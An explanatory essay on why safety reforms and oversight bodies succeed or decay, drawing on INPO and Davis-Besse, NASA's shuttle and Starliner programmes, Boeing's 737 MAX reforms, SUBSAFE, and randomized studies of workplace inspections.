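The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon recommended in 2011 that oil companies set up a body to inspect one another. The commission's model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, which American nuclear plant owners founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. One cause of that accident was a relief valve that stuck open while operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the incident.

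All American nuclear power companies belong to INPO. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes operators and engineers borrowed from other companies, watches people work, reads maintenance records and questions managers. INPO then rates the plant, traditionally from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Borrowing staff from other plants has the same advantages as the Navy's use of auditors from other shipyards.

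INPO cannot shut a plant, but its ratings put pressure on the plant's management. Its president has discussed them with the industry's assembled chief executives, which embarrasses the chief executive of a badly run plant in front of peers. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Plants have a strong reason to accept this pressure, because another serious accident anywhere could bring stricter rules or closure to all of them. That is why Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. Oil companies have less to fear from a competitor's accident, which may be why their industry's safety body, the Center for Offshore Safety, has never had comparable influence.

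Rees also shows that INPO's pressure could fail for a long time. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had warned the owner's managers for years about poor operation, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their senior managers were to blame, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO went further than a regulator normally would by calling for changes at the top of a private company, but it succeeded only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

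American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since 1979. Unplanned shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one, and the average plant went from producing less than 60 per cent of its possible output to about 90 per cent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because regulation became stricter over the same years and owners had more to gain from keeping reactors running.

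In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, and it wasn't designed to do that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems.

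The corrosion had been going on for years and had left signs outside the lid. Rust was clogging a radiation monitor's filters so fast that staff had to change them every day or two instead of about once a month. Workers kept having to clean boric acid from the air coolers. At the 2000 refuelling, they found reddish deposits on the lid and did not remove them all. For years, managers had also put off cutting larger openings that would have let people inspect the lid properly. People at the plant got used to each of these problems separately, which is normalization of deviance. INPO was evaluating the plant regularly, but none of its visits led anyone to the hole.

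INPO and the regulator both missed the problem. In late 2001 the Commission's staff drafted an order to shut the plant to inspect the nozzles, but agreed to let it run until February. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the regulator about the condition of the lid, and INPO's teams had presumably heard similar reassurances. The plant was also producing electricity reliably, and a two-week evaluation every couple of years is better suited to judging how people work than to finding acid under insulation. Even so, the blocked filters were not hidden, and an experienced engineer from another plant might have asked why they needed changing so often.

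INPO afterwards blamed a focus on production at Davis-Besse. In 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture, and its evaluators began to look for them. Outsiders have trouble judging how well these changes work because INPO keeps its reports and ratings confidential so that plant staff will speak openly. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the public cannot check whether a plant's rating fell before its problems came to light.

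### Does a board make managers careless?

Sean O'Keefe worried that outside approval would blur the accountability of NASA's managers, and a safety board could also make the people in charge feel that safety is someone else's task. John Eggenberger, vice chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, raised the same concern about NASA's proposed technical authority at a board hearing in October 2003. He feared that project engineers would neglect their own responsibility for safety. Major General John Barry, who had served on the Columbia board, replied that programme managers would remain responsible for daily operations, most of which need no waiver. He also argued that a second check is worth the extra bureaucracy in a system where small faults can quickly become disasters.

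They were discussing a body that could approve or refuse waivers, and the worry is weaker for boards that cannot approve anything. A NASA manager can't defend a launch by citing the advisory panel's permission, because the panel doesn't give permission. The Baker Panel's first recommendation placed the duty where Eggenberger wanted it, by calling on BP's directors and executives themselves to take the lead on process safety. There is also little sign that managers were more careful without a board. BP had no such panel before 2005, and its refinery managers were still cutting costs at Texas City.

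The objection applies more strongly to INPO because it grades plants. A manager whose plant gets a good grade has an expert opinion that it is well run, and so may take odd readings less seriously. At Davis-Besse, the owner, INPO and the regulator could each assume that one of the others would have noticed any serious danger. There is no direct evidence that managers there reasoned this way, but it is the same problem Rasmussen described with layers of defence.

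The best protection is probably for a board to state clearly what it did not examine. An INPO team could record that nobody had looked at the bare metal of the reactor lid, so the plant's managers would know that their rating did not cover it. Writing to BP's directors each year that no one comparable to Wilson was reviewing their drilling would have taken almost no effort, and it might have led one of them to ask why.

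## Why did reformed organisations slip back?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had no confidence that renewed vigilance after the accident would, on its own, keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years (Warwick, FlightGlobal, 2003). NASA had already reformed once, after Challenger, and much of that reform had not lasted. NASA has since relapsed again, with a capsule built by Boeing, which had made its own reforms after two airliner crashes.

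### What NASA changed after Challenger, and what it undid

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger. It redesigned the booster joint and moved control of the programme from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, hoping to restore the communication of the Apollo years. Engineers could take part in every level of the readiness reviews, and an astronaut joined the final review. NASA also began recording anomalies to track them over time, and its leaders promised to put safety before schedule. The new safety office had less authority than the Presidential Commission wanted, but Vaughan notes in her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (2006) that the Columbia board thought many of the early changes were good.

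In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, NASA set a goal of cutting shuttle costs by 3 to 5 per cent a year. Some people thought the agency had overreacted to the Commission and built up a bloated safety programme. Daniel Goldin, who became NASA's administrator in 1992, dismissed the idea that budget cuts would affect the shuttle's safety as "a bunch of crap". By 1994 operating costs were down 21 per cent, and an outside review found that most of this came from greater efficiency. The cuts continued, though, and the shuttle's workforce, including contractors, fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. At headquarters, the number of civil servants working on the shuttle dropped from 120 to 12.

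In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that needed much less NASA oversight. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having government engineers check the contractors' work. NASA followed Kraft's advice and in 1996 handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The company kept 35 per cent of any savings it made, but had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees.

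That year Goldin also moved control of the programme back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure from before Challenger. Goldin heard the argument several times but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

NASA had understandable reasons for these decisions. Its budget was flat, it had a space station to build, and the shuttle kept returning safely. But each safe flight after a cut made the next cut look harmless, much as each launch with burned O-rings had made the next one look acceptable. In 2000 a review team warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA had come to believe that it had cut too far and started hiring again, but it did not fully repair the damage. From one budget request to the next, a five-year plan for shuttle upgrades shrank from $1.8 billion to $1.2 billion because the money had to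 cover rising operating costs.

Schedule pressure also returned. The White House had put the over-budget space station on probation, and NASA's leaders wanted to prove themselves by launching a connecting module called Node 2 in February 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

### How foam became a maintenance job

The shuttle's fuel tank was never supposed to shed foam that could hit the shuttle. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known this would happen. However, NASA had always expected to replace some tiles between flights and had budgeted for it. Vaughan thinks having this routine for dealing with the damage helps explain why there was no series of worried memos about foam like the one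 about the O-rings.

The reforms after Challenger did not change this routine. During the Commission's investigation in 1986, the shuttle's programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, cited NASA's handling of foam as an example of good risk management.

Some of the largest pieces came from a ramp of foam near a strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. In 1983 the ramp lost a 19-by-12-inch piece. NASA recorded an in-flight anomaly, which someone had to resolve or show was safe before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly after workers had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause of the foam loss. In 1992 an even larger piece came off. One NASA office classified the damage as an accepted risk, which at least acknowledged that it could harm the crew, while another decided that foam loss was not a safety issue at all.

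When foam from the same ramp hit a booster in October 2002, NASA's photo analysts recommended recording another anomaly. Managers refused, for the first time for any loss they knew of from that ramp. Instead they asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by 5 December, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight. The board found that the case for launching the next shuttle wrongly described the ramp's design as unchanged. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99 per cent chance that the ramp would not shed foam again. The ramp shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about one in ten. That count includes Columbia's last flight and two losses that nobody had noticed at the time.

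Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and a piece of foam from the ramp struck its left wing. Worried engineers tried to get satellite pictures of the damage, but managers blocked the requests, partly because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. As on the eve of Challenger's launch, managers expected engineers to prove there was a danger. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven people aboard.

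### The second return to flight

A task group of outside experts then checked whether NASA had made the 15 changes that the Columbia board required before another launch. In 2005 it concluded that NASA had completed 12 of them. Seven members added a much harsher statement to the group's report, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They agreed that many improvements were real but thought that NASA's managers were falling back into old habits.

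They complained most about a phrase they kept hearing, "best effort". NASA would promise a specific result, find it difficult, and then turn the requirement into a goal. Engineers built some equipment before anyone had written down what it needed to do. At one review a senior manager said that items did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody in the room objected. The tank project listed its certification gaps in a separate document to avoid requesting waivers. Critics had attacked NASA for having too many waivers, and this kept the number down without meeting any more requirements.

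Crippen and colleagues also criticised NASA's launch dates. The shuttle was grounded for about two and a half years, but for most of that time the next launch was officially only a few months away. Engineers therefore chose repairs they could finish quickly, and several told the group they would have chosen differently if they had known how much time they had. NASA had encouraged people to speak up, with limited results: "More people were talking, but not many more were listening." When the group asked why NASA accepted the danger of ice hitting the shuttle's underside, the official reason was still flight history.

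This was a minority view, and those who held it admitted they had the advantage of hindsight. They also criticised NASA for promising to follow every recommendation before working out which ones would reduce risk most, so they were not simply complaining that it had done too little. They wrote before the shuttle flew again, and the flight supported at least one of their warnings. Some officials had called the redesigned tank "fixed" or the "safest ever", but on 26 July 2005 it shed a piece of foam weighing almost a pound, which missed the shuttle. NASA grounded the fleet, changed the tank again and did not launch another shuttle for a year. It had kept flying after foam came off in 2002, so some of the reform had taken hold.

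### Starliner

NASA's next relapse came in a different programme. In 2014 it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other was grounded. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the station on its first test flight, without a crew, in 2019 because of a coding error. On the second test flight, in May 2022, three thrusters at the rear failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

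Isaacman later said that the investigations of these flights had often failed to reach the root cause. According to Aerospace America, he complained that they had treated a problem with a quick fix or accepted it as an "unexplained anomaly". Even before the 2019 flight, tests had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them to withstand. NASA accepted the risk for the first crewed flight without settling that question, much as it had done with foam.

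Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched in Starliner on 5 June 2024. As they approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the crew docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing over whether Starliner could safely take the astronauts home.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes an independent investigation whose results NASA released on 19 February 2026. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. Some thought NASA's staff had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. The same reversal of the burden of proof occurred before the Challenger launch and during Columbia's last flight. Some also felt that optimistic managers were lobbying for the capsule, and one person compared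 arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". People shouted in meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so staff went to all of them in case managers made the decision at one. Technical teams complained that they had too little time to study the data.

Yet the cautious side prevailed, and in September 2024 NASA brought Starliner back empty. The astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX capsule. During Starliner's descent another thruster failed, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. If that had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The investigators found that the discussions, though badly conducted, had focused mainly on crew safety throughout. Starliner was only a partial relapse, because NASA again accepted a recurring fault before launch but listened to its doubters before the return flight.

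NASA did not formally call the flight a mishap until the report came out, about twenty months after the docking. It then classified Starliner as Type A, its most serious category, which covers any accident that costs at least $2 million, as well as an unexpected loss of control. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) put the cost at about $200 million. Charlie Precourt of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who was supposed to decide how the crew got home. Similarly, when NASA refused to record an anomaly in October 2002, it removed the duty to resolve the foam problem before the next launch.

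The investigators named three root causes, all of them organisational:

- NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract in its early years, so it lacked the knowledge of the spacecraft that it needed to approve it.
- Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during the design, which left thrusters operating outside the conditions they were qualified for.
- NASA's commercial crew programme wanted two successful providers so much that it accepted more risk.

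NASA conceded that wanting two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" but gave few details, and at the same briefing he defended the need for more than one way to carry crews. That policy is sensible, but it leaves the pressure to approve Starliner in place. Isaacman also promised not to fly another crew until engineers had understood and corrected the thruster problem. In February 2026 engineers still did not know the root cause, according to Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026).

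The schedule had also been tight. In the five years before the crewed flight, the Starliner programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. The minority of the task group had warned NASA in 2005 about the effect of such launch dates.

### Boeing

After Starliner's first flight went wrong, NASA planned to interview Boeing employees about the company's workplace culture before any astronauts flew. By then, two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

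Boeing's reforms combined several of the remedies NASA had tried. In 2019 it created a company-wide safety organisation and a safety committee on its board. Engineers began reporting through the company's chief engineer instead of the managers responsible for selling and delivering each aircraft. Boeing also expanded Speak Up, a system that let employees report concerns anonymously. In 2021 it appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer.

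Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up an expert panel. Its 24 members reviewed thousands of pages and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024 the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture. Many employees did not understand how the new safety procedures applied to their work, and some doubted that Speak Up would protect them from retaliation.

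The panel also looked at the Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to approve designs and aircraft on its behalf, because it has too few staff to check them all itself. These employees have to be able to refuse an aircraft that Boeing wants to deliver. The panel found that Boeing had made them more independent by changing who managed them. But the company could still retaliate through their pay or their place on the furlough list.

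In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the representative had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards.

On 5 January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX over Oregon. Nobody died, and the pilots landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it for a repair and closed it without the bolts. Nobody had made the required record of its removal, so no inspector knew to check it. The safety board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight,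 and criticised the FAA for failing to make the company fix repeated problems with its records of removed parts.

Boeing's crashes began with a design error, and moving engineers out of the programmes' chain of command was a reasonable response. But the new engineering structure could do little about a manufacturing problem like a missing bolt. BP had made a similar mistake by reforming its refineries but not its drilling. The door plug therefore doesn't prove that all of Boeing's reforms had failed. The FAA's allegation is stronger evidence of relapse, because Congress had specifically tried to stop companies from interfering with the regulator's representatives.

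After the accident the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 of the 737 MAX a month and put more inspectors in its factories. It has since relaxed some of these controls. In 2025 it gave Boeing a three-year renewal of its authority to use its own employees as representatives, and in October it raised the production limit to 42. The FAA had also taken over issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, but in September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing in alternate weeks. Alternating lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own, which is better than handing all the work back.

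The Justice Department also eased its oversight of Boeing. A plea agreement over the crashes would have given the company an independent monitor, but a judge rejected it, and a new agreement in 2025 let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead. Boeing therefore entered 2026 under lighter supervision than a year earlier. Improvements in its factories may have justified some of this change, but the company was also trying to increase production, and the later history of NASA's reforms suggests that this is a bad time to reduce oversight.

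### A simulation of how reforms decay

In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) tried to simulate how NASA's history would have changed with a larger safety budget. They were studying the independent technical authority that NASA had just created, and NASA helped pay for the work.

System dynamics represents an organisation as a set of quantities that raise or lower one another over time. The researchers began with a few feedback loops. When launches succeed, managers expect more of them, which increases the pressure to launch and, for a while, produces more successes. That pressure, along with budget cuts, takes money and attention away from safety. Success in fixing problems also makes people complacent, so they put even less effort into safety. Accidents usually take years to happen, and until then the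 cuts appear harmless. In the simulation, risk rose slowly until an accident revived the safety effort, and then the cycle started again. The researchers concluded that a programme should examine its safety most carefully when it seems to be doing very well.

They then built a fuller model with nine connected parts, including staffing, the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttle and the technical authority. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30 per cent in either direction. In more than 75 per cent of the runs, the authority had lasting success. It quickly became effective, weakened somewhat as people came to see safety as a solved problem, and then held fairly steady.

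In the remaining runs the authority collapsed. It began well, but it had too few people or too little support to keep up with its work. It lost credibility, which reduced its influence and made it even less effective. Accidents then brought new money for safety analysis, but too late, because people no longer took the authority seriously. Its overworked engineers eventually granted many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

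The researchers also looked for early signs of collapse. The number of waivers was a poor sign because waivers piled up only after risk had begun to rise quickly. The number of problems under investigation gave an earlier warning. As it grew, engineers at first worked faster, but eventually they had to cut corners, and their weaker solutions let more problems return. Perhaps the most promising sign was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers. Engineers know which jobs carry prestige, and good ones will avoid an office that everyone ignores. By that measure, NASA's loss of more than a fifth of its civil servants in 2025 should be more worrying than any recent count of waivers.

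The 75 per cent figure is the share of simulated runs that went well, given the researchers' equations and chosen range of inputs, so it does not show that three in four real reforms succeed. The researchers also built complacency into the model, so the simulated safety effort unsurprisingly decayed. NASA replaced this version of the authority within about two years, so the forecast cannot be compared with what happened. The simulations are useful because they show that very similar reforms could start equally well and end very differently. An organisation that judges a reform by its first few years may be judging it when success and failure are hardest to tell apart.

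Dulac, Owens and colleagues later modelled the development of NASA's next spacecraft in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2007), based partly on interviews with 44 employees. In the simulation, enforcing the schedule very strictly changed the completion date by less than 2 per cent but seriously harmed safety. Giving safety work a higher priority reduced costs, because engineers had less to redo. These results also come from a model, but they fit the complaints about unrealistic launch dates in 2005 and before Starliner's flight.

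### Too little power, or the wrong beliefs?

One explanation for these relapses is that the people who were supposed to say no had too little power and money. This fits the years after Challenger well. NASA's safety offices got their funds from the activities they were supposed to check, so they shrank when those budgets did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff lacked the resources, independence and authority to do much, although NASA had told it in briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of trouble. The explanation also fits the timing, since the reforms weakened as the budget tightened. It may also help explain why the Navy's SUBSAFE programme has lasted so much longer, since its programme managers cannot waive a requirement alone and its safety office can hold up a submarine's certification. Boeing, by contrast, still paid the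 regulator's representatives, who might have to say no to it.

But NASA had accepted foam strikes before any of the cuts of the 1990s. O'Connor's career also fits this explanation poorly. O'Connor had resigned in 1996 over a change that seemed dangerous, and so was plainly willing to take a stand. In 2002 O'Connor returned as NASA's head of safety, and that October attended the readiness review held after foam had hit the booster. O'Connor questioned the reasoning about foam, and the review agreed to call it an accepted risk, but the launch went ahead. In 2006 O'Connor formally opposed a launch because of foam. NASA's safety staff had more authority by then, which may be part of the reason, but the larger reason was surely that after Columbia nobody could believe foam was harmless.

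Vaughan argues that NASA developed a "culture of production", in which people came to see meeting the schedule and following procedure as proof of good engineering. They could therefore do their jobs conscientiously and still accept a growing risk. This would explain why the same reasoning survived so many changes of staff. By 2024 NASA had separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, yet engineers working on Starliner again felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

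A defender of the structural view could fairly reply that these authorities had little information to work with, because NASA's hands-off contract had left the agency knowing too little about the capsule. The historian Alexander Brown, writing in the same volume as Vaughan, describes a widening gap at NASA between managing engineering and doing it. Even a formally independent engineer is in a weak position without having seen the test data.

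The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Vaughan also thinks money and power matter. She traces the culture of production largely to the White House and Congress, which expected NASA to do too much with too little, and she supports a stronger safety organisation. But she does not think reorganising the safety staff will be enough while everyone else works under the same pressures.

The cultural explanation is harder to act on. On 16 December 2003, after the Columbia accident, NASA advertised for a contractor to study its culture. It asked for proposals by 6 January, later allowing ten more days, and wanted evidence of change within six months. Only 40 per cent of staff initially answered the survey. After Vaughan explained the problem to administrators at headquarters, two of them asked why NASA could not simply replace the engineers who had backed down. She suggested bringing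 in outside sociologists and anthropologists to observe the organisation, and replacing them every year before they came to share its assumptions. This might work, but she acknowledges that researchers know less about organisations that have reversed a slide. Identifying dangerous beliefs before an accident is also much harder than blaming culture afterwards.

An organisation should probably start with authority and funding, because outsiders can check who signs a waiver and who pays that person's salary. But it also needs to re-examine the problems it already considered normal when the reform began. NASA had accepted foam strikes before Challenger, and it knew about Starliner's overheating thrusters before the capsule first flew. A new safety body that examines only new problems will leave decisions like these unreviewed.

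## How could anyone tell that a remedy worked?

NASA lost Challenger on the space shuttle's 25th flight, then flew 87 missions safely before losing Columbia on the 113th. When Columbia launched in January 2003, those 87 flights were respectable statistical evidence that the reforms after Challenger had worked. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been (24/25)^87, or about 3 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent threshold that researchers in many fields use to identify a real effect.

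The calculation's weak point was its figure of 1 in 25, which came from a single accident. One loss in 25 flights could result from bad luck at a risk of 1 in 1,000, or from good luck at a risk of 1 in 5. Stopping the count at the accident also biased the estimate upward. After Columbia, the record stood at 2 losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57, as The New York Times (2005) noted. At that risk, 87 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in five even without reform.

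NASA made 22 more flights before it retired the shuttle in 2011, and all of them returned safely. These are even weaker evidence for the second round of reforms:

| Risk on each flight | Chance of 87 safe flights in a row | Chance of 22 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in 25 | 3% | 41% |
| 2 in 113 | 21% | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 80% |

NASA lost 2 shuttles in 113 flights. If a remedy had left that risk unchanged, the probability of an unbroken run of safe flights would have fallen below 5 per cent only after 168 flights. The shuttle flew only 135 times in thirty years.

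The shuttle may well have become safer, but counting accidents could not show that it had. NASA's engineers also tried to calculate the risk from what they knew about the vehicle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes one attempt, which used a model of the shuttle's hazards from late in the program and thirty years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. A study by the shuttle's safety office, reported by collectSPACE in 2011, put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, up to and including Challenger's. On those figures, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of getting through its first 24 flights without a disaster, so the record that had reassured managers was mostly luck.

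This method can estimate how much a particular repair reduced the risk, which an accident count can't. But it includes only the hazards that engineers know about. In the shuttle's early years, managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and engineers put it at about 1 in 100. In 2005, after more than two years of repairs, NASA raised its estimate of the danger, which a spokesman said was "because we have a better understanding" of the shuttle. Anyone judging the reforms by that estimate would have concluded that they had made the shuttle more dangerous.

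### Sixteen submarines, then one

The US Navy's record looks far more convincing. According to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since creating SUBSAFE it has lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and had not been certified under the programme. *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), a list by the director of the Navy's history office, includes no later sinking of a submarine in service. At the old rate, the Navy should have lost about 18 submarines in the 55 years after Thresher, and the chance of losing one or none would have been less than one in a million.

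So something changed, but SUBSAFE cannot explain all of it. Leaving out the Second World War, Cox's list has twelve submarines that sank in service from 1915 to 1963. Five of them sank after collisions, one after running aground and one after a battery explosion. SUBSAFE does little to stop two vessels colliding. Yet the Navy stopped losing submarines that way too. (It may have helped some to survive. In 2005 the San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed and still managed to surface.)

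Better designs and different operations could also explain why fewer submarines were lost after SUBSAFE. Nuclear submarines don't have to keep coming up to recharge their batteries, so they are less exposed to surface traffic, and crews had better sonar and navigation. The timing supports this, because losses were already becoming rarer before SUBSAFE. The Navy lost nine submarines in the 27 years up to 1941, but only three, including Thresher, in the 18 years from the end of the war to Thresher's loss. It is doubtful whether Thresher should count, because its loss prompted the reform being assessed, as Challenger's did. Without it, two losses remain before SUBSAFE and one after. If those three had fallen at random over the whole 73 years, there would be a 15 per cent chance that no more than one fell in the last 55.

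That probably underrates SUBSAFE. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that a fair comparison needs accident rates for the same activity over a common period of operation. Losses per year don't account for how many submarines the Navy had or how long they spent underwater, and nuclear submarines stay underwater much longer than earlier ones did.

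The Soviet and Russian navies are a rough comparison group. Cox's list includes seven of their submarines that sank at sea with crews aboard from 1968 onwards, so modern technology was evidently not enough by itself to prevent sinkings. But fires, explosions and a collision caused most of these losses, and only one submarine is known to have sunk in a test dive, as Thresher did. The contrast is therefore better evidence of the US Navy's general standards of design and training than of SUBSAFE's effect in particular. The programme has probably prevented some sinkings, but nobody can say how many of the missing 17 it prevented.

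### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Even with more accidents to count, it would be hard to tell which reform had worked, because organisations rarely make one change at a time. After Thresher sank, the Navy reviewed submarine design, construction, operation and crew training, and wrote only part of the result into SUBSAFE. It then changed the programme's safety criteria 37 times in eleven years. NASA redesigned its booster joint, its management and its readiness reviews in the same 32 months, so the new joint alone could account for a run of safe years afterwards.

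Reforms also tend to follow unusually bad periods. Levine (2012) pointed out in testimony to Congress, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*, that a workplace's injury rate usually falls soon after a sharp rise, whether or not anyone intervenes. If inspectors arrive during the bad year, they will seem to have caused the recovery even if they had no effect. The same would be true of a new safety office or a new chief engineer.

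Better reporting can push the figures the other way. In the late 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large factories for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large factories then more than doubled, though the factories had not become twice as dangerous. A good dissent channel or audit should likewise turn up more problems at first, so an organisation that judges it by the number of reported problems may end it even though it is working.

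Levine gave another example from OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems. Members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industry, but an employer needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average companies adopt the recommended methods and the methods have no effect. Some will have fewer injuries two years later by chance, and only those can join. Their records will show an improvement that coincides with the new methods. The study of company whistleblowing systems could not fully rule out a similar problem.

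Researchers' choice of cases adds to the problem. Investigators spend years on an organisation that has had a disaster and almost no time on a similar one that made the same compromises without having one. Some sociologists have tried to correct this by studying "high reliability organisations", which run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson think these are poor models for something like the shuttle. In peacetime a carrier can easily postpone flying in bad weather, and air traffic controllers exist mainly to keep aircraft apart, so neither faces the usual conflict between safety and production. Engineers also understand the technology in both almost completely. Dulac, Marais and Leveson add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate. Their criticism applies to some extent to the Columbia board's use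 of SUBSAFE, which the board chose as a model partly because of its good record.

### An experiment with inspectors

Government safety inspection is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested in something close to an experiment. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 workplaces that had not been picked, matching them by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size. They counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that inspectors check, so that better record-keeping after an inspection would not look like more injuries.

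Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26 per cent. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close. But the estimates were fairly imprecise, and the data would also fit a fall in injuries of only 2 per cent.

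Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, but reviewers at the Department of Labor rated its evidence of cause and effect only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it had chosen from, so they had to find comparison firms themselves. Cal/OSHA may have picked some of those firms for inspection and never visited them. The objection is correct, but it probably doesn't weaken the study much, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

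The same researchers later found a better test. OSHA used to list the workplaces with the highest injury rates in the country, and when a local office could not inspect all of those in its area, software chose among them at random. This time the researchers knew which workplaces had been in the draw. Arnold Ventures, the charity that funded the study, summarised it in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The study covered 13,251 workplaces. Those selected for inspection had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over about four years, and the effect on those actually inspected was a 4 per cent reduction. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. The charity called the result "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence".

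In the published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the effect at 9 per cent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The earlier 4 per cent figure did not correct for the fact that about a quarter of the workplaces not drawn for inspection were inspected within the next three years anyway. This hides part of the benefit and helps explain the gap between the two figures. Employers reported these injuries themselves, but when Johnson and colleagues left out every workplace that OSHA had cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being selected became slightly larger.

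Other methods give a wider range of answers. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list, and estimated that an inspection cut injuries by about 20 per cent. An earlier report made the same comparison with only one year of data and found little effect, as did Li and Singleton when they used that year alone. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled 12 studies and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, but the studies disagreed so much that the average means little, and most were not experiments. The two most recent studies suggested a reduction of 11 per cent. The safest conclusion seems to be that an inspection cuts injuries by roughly 4 to 9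 per cent.

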